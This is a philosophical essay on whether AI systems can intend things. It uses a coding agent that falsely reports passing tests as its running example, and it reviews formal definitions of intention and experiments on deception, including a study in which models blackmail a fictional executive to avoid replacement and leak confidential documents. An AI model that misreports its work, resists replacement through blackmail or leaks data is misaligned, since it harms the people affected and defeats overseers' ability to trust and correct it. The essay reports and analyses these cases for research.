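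Suppose the coding agent has ended a thousand sessions, using fifty different messages. For someone who has the instructions for each session, the rule "it sends whichever message closes the session", with thirty exceptions, is much shorter than a list of a thousand endings, so the pattern is real. If a report of success had closed every session in the log, "it always reports success" would be shorter still and fit just as well, and only new sessions with different rules could distinguish the two descriptions. Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations might remain equally good however much one observed, and he thought there would then be no fact about which was right.

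DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that such views still ascribe too many mental states to artificial systems. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* offers the partial reply that a chess computer's "beliefs" concern only the game, whereas a language model has belief-like states on almost every subject people write about and can combine them. This is a reason to rank language models above chess computers, but it doesn't establish where on the scale intention begins.

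An online essay in Dennett's memory, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what language models do. Developers do not write the solution to a task into a model, as ordinary programmers do, so they have no plan to consult when explaining its behavior. A commenter replied that the essay had overlooked a better version of the design stance, in which the training process counts as the designer, much as people speak of evolution designing an animal's adaptations. The commenter thought the intentional stance added little for a program that sorts images, but expected it to become more useful for agents built from language models.

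Their disagreement matters for arguments about AI risk. The essay mentions that some models, given certain prompts, express a desire not to be shut down. Someone who fears that an AI agent will resist shutdown may not care whether the desire is real, because the harm would come from what the agent does. For that argument, the intentional stance seems to be enough only if its predictions hold in situations that have not yet arisen, where the design stance can predict something different. If training rewarded the coding agent for reporting success, the design stance suggests that it will keep reporting success even when doing so keeps the session open, while the intentional stance suggests that it will switch to whatever closes the session. Anyone who argues for a risk from the intentional stance alone therefore needs evidence that its predictions remain accurate in new circumstances.

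### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

Most philosophers do not accept that being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if one can interpret its behaviour, under some suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it is raining. He defines quasi-desires in the same way, and leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief. If we extend the definition to intentions, the coding agent quasi-intended to end the task if it behaved as something with that intention would. No discovery about its inner workings could make this false as long as the behaviour fits, so a quasi-intention is the same thing as an intention on the pattern reading.

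Chalmers grants that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that they are too easy to have to be much help. By this standard, ELIZA, a very basic chatbot of the 1960s, would quasi-desire to know more about its user. Congdon adds that prompting a model to play a villain can immediately reverse its quasi-beliefs, which looks more like a prediction of what fits the context than like a state of mind. Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistency, which he thinks current models have.

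Quasi-states are easy to attribute, which is no problem for someone who only wants to predict behaviour. But Chalmers also wants them to help explain behaviour, which is harder. If a quasi-desire is only a pattern in what the agent does, then "it printed the message because it quasi-desired to finish" places the message in that pattern without identifying a cause, much as "he is late because he is always late" does. The prefix can also mislead. Chalmers uses it to leave open whether the system has real intentions, but a reader may take "quasi-intention" to mean that it has none.

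### Causes inside the system

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every conversation that could take place within an hour. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, although it would only be looking things up. Block needed the machine only as a thought experiment, though defenders of behavioural tests object that nobody could build it because there are far too many possible conversations. If the machine would have no intentions, then intention depends partly on what produces the behaviour.

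Functionalists accept this. They hold that the sentence about the coding agent is true if a state representing the end of the session helped select the message as a means of bringing it about. The sentence is false if the message came from habit, even if the logs look the same.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. On an informational theory, for instance, a state can represent the end of the session by carrying information about whether the session is over. On a teleosemantic theory, the state must also have the function of carrying that information, perhaps because training preserved it for that reason. For the sentence about the coding agent to be true, the system must have such a representation,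 and the representation must also have played a part in choosing the message.

A system can also announce an intention it lacks. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small vending business in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The paralysed woman who still intends to phone her brother would reach for the telephone if she could, but Claudius apparently had no state that would have led it to deliver anything. On a functionalist account, its announcement was therefore false.

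David Marr, who studied vision, held that one can describe an information-processing system by its task, by the procedure that carries out the task, or by the physical parts that run the procedure, and that these descriptions do not compete. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses this distinction to answer people who dismiss all questions about whether functional attributions are true on the ground that a language model only predicts the next piece of text. A person checking whether a room is too hot compares signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive nerve cells, and both descriptions are true. In the same way, a complete account of the coding agent's arithmetic would leave open whether some of it amounts to choosing a means to an end.

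A more serious difficulty, which already divides functionalists about belief, is how much a state must share with its human counterpart. Jerry Fodor, for example, required thoughts to have parts that recombine systematically, as words do in sentences. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that the right standard depends on what one wants to explain. Vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cells, so a biologist will include one kind of cell in the definition of vision when studying vertebrates, but not when studying all animals.

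This allows for intentions in machines but does not require anyone to recognise them. The paper's own example of mental imagery is a reason for caution. Some people report having no mental images but can still work out accurately how an object would look if they turned it. We conclude that they do the task without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it, because the word implies a particular way of doing the task. According to the paper, belief and desire are less demanding, because people ascribe them based on stable behaviour. If intention is like them, a state with the right effects would be enough.

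### Borrowed purposes

John Searle thought that no causal role was enough. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared three sentences about thirst. When a man says he is thirsty, he reports a state he really has, and Searle called its intentionality intrinsic. When the man says his lawn is thirsty, he speaks as if the lawn had such a state, but it doesn't. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived from theirs.

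For Searle, the sentence about the coding agent could be literally true only if the system had intrinsic intentionality, which he thought required at least the capacity for consciousness. He used the Chinese room (1980) to argue that a program could not supply intrinsic intentionality. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. His answers may be perfect, but he understands none of them. Many critics replied that the whole room understands, even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

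The words "All tests pass" have derived intentionality because English speakers gave them their meaning. The purpose of ending the task is less clearly derived, since neither the programmer nor, presumably, whoever set up the training had a purpose that the false report served. Searle would therefore have to treat "in order to end the task" as an as-if description, like saying that a lawn is thirsty.

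Dennett replied that human purposes are derived too. He imagined someone who builds a robot to protect him while he hibernates for several centuries. The robot must find energy, avoid dangers and make plans its builder never thought of. Its purposes come from its builder, and Dennett argued that people, as machines for preserving genes, got theirs from natural selection in much the same way. Searle thought this absurd, because natural selection has no purposes to pass on. He also warned that if as-if intentionality were enough, water running downhill would be trying to reach the bottom.

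Observation seems unlikely to settle this disagreement, and a safety researcher may not need to settle it. Searle could accept that some state in the coding agent selected the false report, and would have selected something else under other rules, but still refuse to call that state an intention. The researcher's predictions would be unaffected, although anyone who agreed with Searle would have to read "intended" as a figure of speech.

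### Must a system mean something to intend something?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further than Searle and deny that a model's words have even derived meaning. They argue that words have literal meaning on a given occasion only if their producer has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees something caught in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a baseball bat, and everyone else assumes that she means one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. Her intention fixed the meaning of "bat", although another interpretation was much more natural.

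They define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, such as the one that leads Sita from her thought of the animal to the word "bat". They do not require a speaker to think about her intentions. A functionalist could accept this definition, so their second premise is a claim about how models work inside. They support this premise by pointing out that a model receives text as numbered fragments, and that "bat" gets the same number whichever kind of bat the text is about.

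This is true only of the input. Each layer of the network then adjusts its representation of a fragment to fit the surrounding text, so "bat" in a passage about caves and "bat" in a passage about cricket lead to different internal states. The thought experiment about a language called English\* is harder to answer. English\* has the same sentences as English, in the same statistical patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights, so the weights do not seem to depend on what the sentences mean. This argument is weaker for a coding agent whose training included running code, because its score depended on whether the program worked, and swapping the meanings of "pass" and "fail" would break that connection.

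Other philosophers reject the first premise. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, but Lucy has still said something false about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him. A model might acquire names in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do, since she could instead have given it to her pet aardvark. In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a view that doesn't require even that intention. On their view, a system's name for something can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that many names have no such source. And if a famous boxer were the main source of the information associated with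 "Muhammad" in the training data, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer.

Cappelen and Dever have since claimed, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), that systems such as ChatGPT literally have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions, such as "ChatGPT answered a question", and argue that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief, and action implies intention. By this reasoning, the coding agent had an intention, because it reported a result and reporting is an action. A critic will object that this assumes the agent acted, which is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever regard the ordinary descriptions as evidence that a theory of mind should respect, rather than as loose talk. But even if they are right, their argument shows only that the agent had some intention, which might have been to report the results or simply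 to complete the summary.

The argument from meaning also counts against only some kinds of intention. If "All tests pass" meant nothing when the agent printed it, the agent did not lie, because it asserted nothing. The programmer would have read a meaning into the message. But the agent could still have used the message to close the session, as someone can use a password in a language they don't know. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack intentions to communicate, but allow that a model might implicitly intend to predict the next piece of text.

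### Intentions within a role

One could instead treat the agent's apparent intention as part of a fiction. It is true within the stories that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, although he never existed. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Murray Shanahan and his colleagues proposed in 2023 that people think of a chatbot as playing a role, so that they can use everyday psychology without taking it literally. They avoided strong claims about whether models really have mental states. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* constructs a stricter view, on which models have none. On that view, the sentence about the coding agent is at best true within the fiction. It is true there if the system portrays an assistant who reports success in order to finish, and false if it portrays, say, an honest assistant who has misread the results. Similarly, it is true within the fiction that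 the character Claudius intended to make the delivery in a blazer.

In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan describes the underlying model as a simulator that generates many possible characters "in superposition". He has illustrated this elsewhere with a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then reruns that last step, it may name a different object that fits the same answers, so it had not settled on one. The coding agent's log might likewise fit both an assistant who is keen to finish and one who has misread the tests. If rerunning the last few steps sometimes produced one and sometimes the other, it would be wrong to say the agent had been set on ending the task all along.

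*Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that a role is normally played by an actor with real intentions. When an improvised character sounds angry, it is because the actor really intends to portray anger. If a model has no real mental states, it is unclear why treating it as a character predicts its behavior so well. A defender can reply that the model recombines patterns from human writing, as in the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, where players add to a text after seeing only a fragment of what came before. According to the paper, this explanation fits early models, whose tone and personality drifted, much better than current assistants, which stay in character while they search the web and take in new information.

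Something must keep the character steady, but it need not be an agent with beliefs and intentions, and only an investigation of the model's workings could show whether it is. The comparison with theatre also becomes less apt once a system has tools, because an actor who plays a thief doesn't steal anything, whereas an AI agent that plays a careless assistant may really delete files. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* concedes that literal talk of belief becomes more legitimate as developers give systems ways to consult the outside world, and that the same applies to some degree to goals and intentions.

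### What would have the intention?

All these accounts need "it" to refer to something in "it printed the message". The weights are a poor candidate, since the same weights can serve thousands of sessions with conflicting tasks. Congdon reports that Chalmers rejects them because numbers do not compute anything until a machine runs them. The weights may give every session a tendency to end with false reports, much as a person may tend to cut corners, but an intention to end a particular task has to exist during that task.

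It also cannot belong to a particular machine, since providers move a conversation between machines that also serve other customers. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this with an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one click to the next although no single computer holds it. Chalmers considers a virtual object of this kind, but notes that a provider can replace the model mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner. He settles on the thread, a series of steps that each receive the conversation so far from the previous step.

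Jonathan Birch thinks the impression of a lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his example of a chat whose steps run in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, connected only by the transcript. Sharing a patient's notes does not make two doctors the same person. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of a model, unlike two doctors, are functional duplicates. This matters because an intention has to last until the person acts on it. If some state in the coding agent favoured ending the task, the next machine could rebuild that state from the same weights and text. If the provider changed the model, only what the text conveyed would carry over. Congdon expects that even alternating between two models word by word would produce coherent replies, and suspects that threads,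 if they exist, exist only on a very small scale.

Keeling and Street attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to the character. They compare a chat with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a bard. We could predict the game by attributing minds to the queen and the bard, but the minds of Roberta and Callum explain it better. Keeling and Street argue that a conversation with a language model has no simpler explanation of this kind, so the character plausibly has a mind if Dennett is right about real patterns. They locate that mind in the exchange between user and model, which keep predicting each other. This account fits a companion chatbot better than the coding agent, which may work alone for an hour after a single instruction.

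For the coding agent, the whole system during a single session seems the best candidate. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier paper by Shanahan, separates the bare model from the system built around it, and finds that the idea of beliefs at least makes sense for the system. The same distinction helps with intention. The model receives the test results through tools. A state that selected the message would probably be in the model, but the message closes the session only because the scaffolding responds to it, so sending it is a means of ending the task only within the larger system.

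The people who built and deployed the system have intentions, and they may be responsible for the false report even if none of them wanted it. But being responsible does not mean their purpose was to end the session. If an operator had told the system to report success whatever the tests showed, the purpose behind the message could be the operator's, and investigators would learn more from his instructions than from looking for a motive in the model.

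## Formal definitions that compute intention from choices

Some computer scientists ask how to calculate intentions, setting aside the question of what kind of thing can have them. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) calculate an agent's intended outcomes from its options, what it believes each would lead to, and how good the results would be for it.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice were going to lose her car anyway, he would still have the same reason to start the fire, so he does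 not intend her loss, even if he knew it would happen. The law sometimes counts near-certain side effects as intended too, such as the deaths of the passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance, but this definition excludes them.

### The false report as a calculation

Suppose the tests have failed and the coding agent can report either "passed" or "failed". Reporting "passed" scores 10 because the task then counts as complete, but it also gives the programmer a false belief. Reporting "failed" scores 0. In one version, the scaffolding closes the task when it finds the word "passed" in the report. In the other, the programmer reads the report and closes the task only if convinced that the tests passed. The table shows what "failed" would score under different guarantees.

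| Guaranteed outcome when the agent reports "failed" | Score if the word alone completes the task | Score if the programmer's belief completes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The programmer believes the tests passed | 0 | 10 |
| The task is complete | 10 | 10 |

The agent intends to complete the task in both versions, because if completion were guaranteed, printing "failed" would be as good as printing "passed". It intends the false belief only when completion depends on that belief. If printing "passed" is enough by itself to complete the task, the false belief is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. An investigator who knows only what the agent printed and how it scored therefore cannot tell whether it intended to deceive anyone.

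Ward and colleagues state the definition in a causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and some variables stand for the agent's decision and its utility, or score. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent decides. Let EU(π) be the expected utility of that policy, meaning its average score weighted by probability, and let π̂ be another policy the agent could have followed. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes O if O belongs to a possibly larger set Y for which

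EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it)

and no smaller part of Y passes the same test. When the word alone completes the task, fixing the false belief gives 10 ≤ 0, which is false, and fixing completion gives 10 ≤ 10, which is true. Fixing both together also gives 10 ≤ 10, so without the rule about smaller parts the false belief would count as intended simply by accompanying completion. When the programmer's belief completes the task, fixing that belief gives 10 ≤ 10 on its own, and fixing nothing gives 10 ≤ 0, so the belief passes.

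Y can be larger than O because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing just one of them would not make her indifferent to giving, but she intends all three.

The full definition also limits intentions to particular circumstances. Suppose the tests pass in half of all sessions. An agent that always reports "passed" averages 10, and one that reports truthfully averages 5. Guaranteeing completion only in the sessions where the tests failed is enough to raise the truthful agent's average to 10. In this comparison, the agent that always reports "passed" intentionally completes the task only in those sessions, because the truthful agent would have completed it in the others anyway.

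The calculation is accurate only to the extent that the diagram and the scores represent the agent's own view. An agent that mistakenly thought the programmer's belief mattered would intend to deceive, even if the scaffolding checked only for the word. If the coding agent prints "All tests pass" from habit, it may have no view of what completes the task. One could still draw a diagram and do the calculation, but the result would not describe that agent.

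### Inferring intention from behaviour

Because a model's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues add a second definition that relies only on behaviour. An investigator fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes would have produced the change, the agent "behaviourally" intended that outcome. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' approach as "behavioral rather than mentalistic", which fits the second definition much better than the first.

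Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose optimally no matter what the investigator fixes, and it must prefer its policy to the alternative only when that policy scores strictly higher. The second condition matters for the coding agent. Once completion is guaranteed, reporting "passed" and reporting "failed" both score 10, so even an optimal agent could keep reporting "passed" although completion had been its only reason for doing so. The investigator could break the tie by giving one extra point for an accurate report.

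The behavioural definition also covers a very broad range of systems, as Ward and colleagues accept. If a second heater keeps the room warm, a thermostat switches the boiler off, so by this test it had intended the room to be warm. They suggest that the definition becomes more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent. This is close to Dennett's position and open to the same objection.

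Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end as usual. Because a guaranteed coin did not change the agent's behaviour, Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent had never intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. The first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own, since nobody tested every combination of outcomes.

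Ward and colleagues guaranteed outcomes for GPT-4 by adding a sentence to the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical attention. In another conversation, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had said the word, and kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. When GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys.

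These are single conversations, and a sentence in a prompt can change the answer for reasons unrelated to a guarantee. In an example from Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make" followed by the explosive's name. A naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, or that the name changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. The name may also have simply triggered a refusal learned in training, in which case the change in behaviour would not be evidence of the translation's purpose.

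### Tests that vary what the recipient knows

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran an experiment closer to the worked example. The model plays an automated trader that has profited from an inside tip and must tell a manager, Amy, whether it received non-public information. In one condition, Amy knows only what the model reports. In the other, she already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot mislead her. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before an output was randomly sampled, so that a chance output would not be mistaken for a preference.

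With no money at stake, Gemma 4 26B's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen 3.6 27B's was 13 points higher. Both figures are averages over positive and negative phrasings of the question. The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with the positive phrasing, but only 8 points and 1 point with the negative. What Amy knew clearly affected the answers, which is evidence of more than a habit of denial. But if a system were set on misleading her, the phrasing of her question should not change the effect so much.

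Shkolnikov also gave the trader the objective of maximising returns and varied whether concealment kept the gains or lost them. If the models had been pursuing that objective, adding it should have reduced concealment when concealment lost the gains. With positively phrased questions, the objective instead raised concealment by 12 points for Gemma when concealment kept the gains and by 3 when it lost them, and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen. He treats this result as exploratory because the models had not reliably registered the payoffs. If they did not register that concealment would lose the gains, the calculation by Ward and colleagues cannot be applied with confidence.

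A simple setting makes it easier to test whether a system drops a means once it becomes useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, it picked up the useless key in only 17% of runs, as one would expect if the key had been a means of reaching the goal. However, three quarters of its non-optimal moves in the grid without a door went towards the key, so it also seems to have had a tendency to move towards keys regardless of their use. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence is not enough and that researchers must examine what the model represents internally.

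Not every measure with "intention" in its name uses such a comparison. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 models whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances. Its "deceptive intention score" compares how often a model correctly answers "yes" when the chain is complete with how often it correctly answers "no" when a link is missing. A model that was right on 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones would score log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, before a correction for any general tendency to answer "yes". But the difference may arise only because a missing link is harder to notice. Wu and colleagues accept that the score cannot by itself distinguish a lie from a systematic error, and combine it with a measure of whether the model contradicts its own answer to an easier question. Shkolnikov objects that even a genuine preference for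 "yes" would not show that the model gained anything by misleading the user. Neither measure therefore identifies an intention to deceive as Ward and colleagues define it.

### How well a goal predicts choices

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's intentional stance. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

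A system may pursue a supposed goal well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then keep whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system's actual choices. The score is the average log probability that this behaviour assigns to those choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

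Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A random guess gives each direction a probability of one half, whose base-2 logarithm is −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives its choice a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction averages 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72, so the score is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.69, 0.19 and 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

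If the coding agent reports "passed" in every session where the tests failed, the goal of completing the task predicts its reports perfectly and scores 1 bit per report. The goal of deceiving the programmer gets the same score, even if printing "passed" is enough to complete the task, because the report always leaves the programmer with a false belief. The measure therefore cannot separate a means from a side effect that always accompanies it. The goal of printing "passed" would also score 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that behaves consistently looks perfectly directed at its own actions, so we learn very little from measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They also note that a goal may fit the observed situations only because it matches the real goal in them.

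Rajcic and Søgaard add that one can always describe a goal in finer detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. The coding agent's reports might likewise fit the goal of ending the session, completing the task or pleasing whoever checks the log. They also point out that the usual diagrams assume a single agent in an otherwise passive environment. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. A programmer who learns to distrust the coding agent's reports would create the same difficulty. Observing an agent in new situations can rule out some of the rival goals. But Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that there are limits to how precisely past behaviour can predict what an agent will do in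 a new environment, even assuming that the agent is guided by a model of the world.

A low score can also mean that a system is incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

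In one task, a model had to measure some blocks with an inaccurate ruler and stack the two tallest. If random picks gave towers averaging 15 cm, the model's measuring skills allowed 18 cm, and its tower reached 17 cm, it would score 2/3. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. A coding agent that could have repaired the program but printed a false report instead would also score low for the goal it was given. The low score would suggest that the agent had not fully used its abilities on the repair, but it would not show that the agent was pursuing another goal.

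### Scoring a whole system

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test for use in regulation. They use "intentionality" to mean behaviour like that of someone with intentions, rather than aboutness, its sense in philosophy. Evaluators would rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), commitment over time, and coherence between means and ends. The average score places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer human oversight. As an example, they give a score of about 3.0, on the second-highest level, to an imagined AI system that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer with little supervision. They suggest requiring the lawyer to approve the key clauses.

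The proposal is a sensible way to decide how closely to supervise a system, since a developer can lower the score by limiting the system's memory or its freedom to start tasks. It is a much weaker measure of intention. Because the five ratings count equally, a system with no purpose and top marks on the other four would average 3.2 and rank as high as the contract drafter. The test also rates systems rather than particular acts, so it could not show whether the coding agent printed its message in order to end the task. Chiappetta and Mahari say the proposal still needs validation, and they have not yet tried it on real systems.

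### How much agency the definitions assume

This work has not settled on a single formal definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) offers another, based on Bratman's work, that leaves out beliefs and other states of mind. It also notes that a standard textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". Still, the definitions state precise conditions for intending something, and none of these conditions mentions consciousness or blame.

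The definitions still presuppose some agency. To use Ward and colleagues' first definition, one must already have labelled something in the diagram as a decision, listed the alternatives and given the agent a utility. This amounts to goal-directed control, the thinnest of the senses of agency. Davidson's unnerved climber shows why the label matters. If one enters the loosening of his hold as a decision, it counts as intentional under the definition, because holding on would be just as good if he were guaranteed to be rid of the other man's weight anyway. The mistake is to treat the movement as a choice, and the definition provides no way to detect it. The definition also doesn't specify whether the coding agent's "decision" is each piece of text, the whole message or its way of handling the entire session.

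The requirement that an agent represent what its actions lead to also excludes some systems that learn from rewards. A "model-free" agent learns which actions were rewarded in which situations, but not what those actions bring about. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) compares such agents with the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of acting with an intention, which, like Davidson's, requires that a want and a belief lead to the act. Being rewarded for a result might count as wanting it, but the paper concedes that it may be a stretch to say that an agent with no model of the world believes anything about its actions.

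Shkolnikov holds that even a model that passed all these tests would lack agency unless its objective was its own, and he knows of no experiment on deception that has shown this. Ward and colleagues set no such condition. In their experiment, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" even though they had given it that goal in the prompt. This seems right about intention, because an employee who books a flight at his manager's request still intends to book it.

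## Behavioural experiments on language models

To apply such definitions to a language model, an experimenter must decide what to change between runs, which depends on the other explanations she needs to rule out. Suppose she finds the false "All tests pass" in hundreds of the coding agent's logs. The agent may have printed it in order to end the task. Or it may have been following instructions that asked for "a closing note confirming that the tests pass". It may have been continuing a familiar kind of text in which repairs succeed, or playing a role set by the prompt, such as a contractor who cuts corners. It may also have misread the test results.

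Training might also have led the model to produce whatever seems likely to score well. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward Seeking* suggests that models which currently do this are probably trying to please the grader without any ulterior motive. That would also be a purpose, but a different one from ending the task. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits* recommends the plainer word "habit" for what tests of this kind measure, because talk of a model's preferences or values can mislead.

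| Rival explanation | What the experimenter can change | What should happen if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | State which instruction takes priority | The behaviour stops |
| Familiar story | Keep the story but make the act useless | The behaviour continues |
| Assigned role | Remove the character and its goal | The behaviour stops |
| Plain error | Remove the motive but keep the task as hard | The behaviour continues |
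| Pleasing a grader | Change what the grader rewards, and tell the model | The behaviour follows the new standard |

Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. If the behaviour stops when the experimenter removes an assigned role, this shows only where the goal came from and does not rule out an intention, as with GPT-4 and "banana".

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported experiments on 16 models from several developers. The researchers cast each model as Alex, an AI system that monitored a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the company was about to replace Alex with another model that day, and whether the prompt had given Alex a goal that conflicted with the company's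 new strategy. The goal was usually to serve American interests. In a second scenario, a supposed rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential blueprints. No prompt told a model to blackmail anyone or leak anything.

The table gives the rates for six of the models, with 100 runs behind each figure.

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
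|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. This is strong evidence against plain error, since a model that sent such messages by accident should sometimes send them without a motive. Some evidence also suggests that models were choosing means to an end. In one run a model wrote to Kyle's wife, and in another a model told the whole staff about the affair, apparently as other ways of stopping him. The functional reading predicts this kind of substitution, but Anthropic gives these runs only as examples and does not say how often models did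 this.

It is harder to establish what end the models were pursuing. In the leaking scenario it could hardly have been survival, because the emails guaranteed that the company would not shut Alex down or restrict it. Claude Opus 4 also leaked documents under each of eight assigned goals, including pairs of opposites, at rates from 2% to 84%. But when the only threat was replacement by a model with the same goals, 12 of the 16 models still blackmailed Kyle at least once. Anthropic suspects several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. It nevertheless describes the models as choosing harmful actions "independently and intentionally". The experiments support this description if it means that the models selected harmful means to some end, though they do not identify that end.

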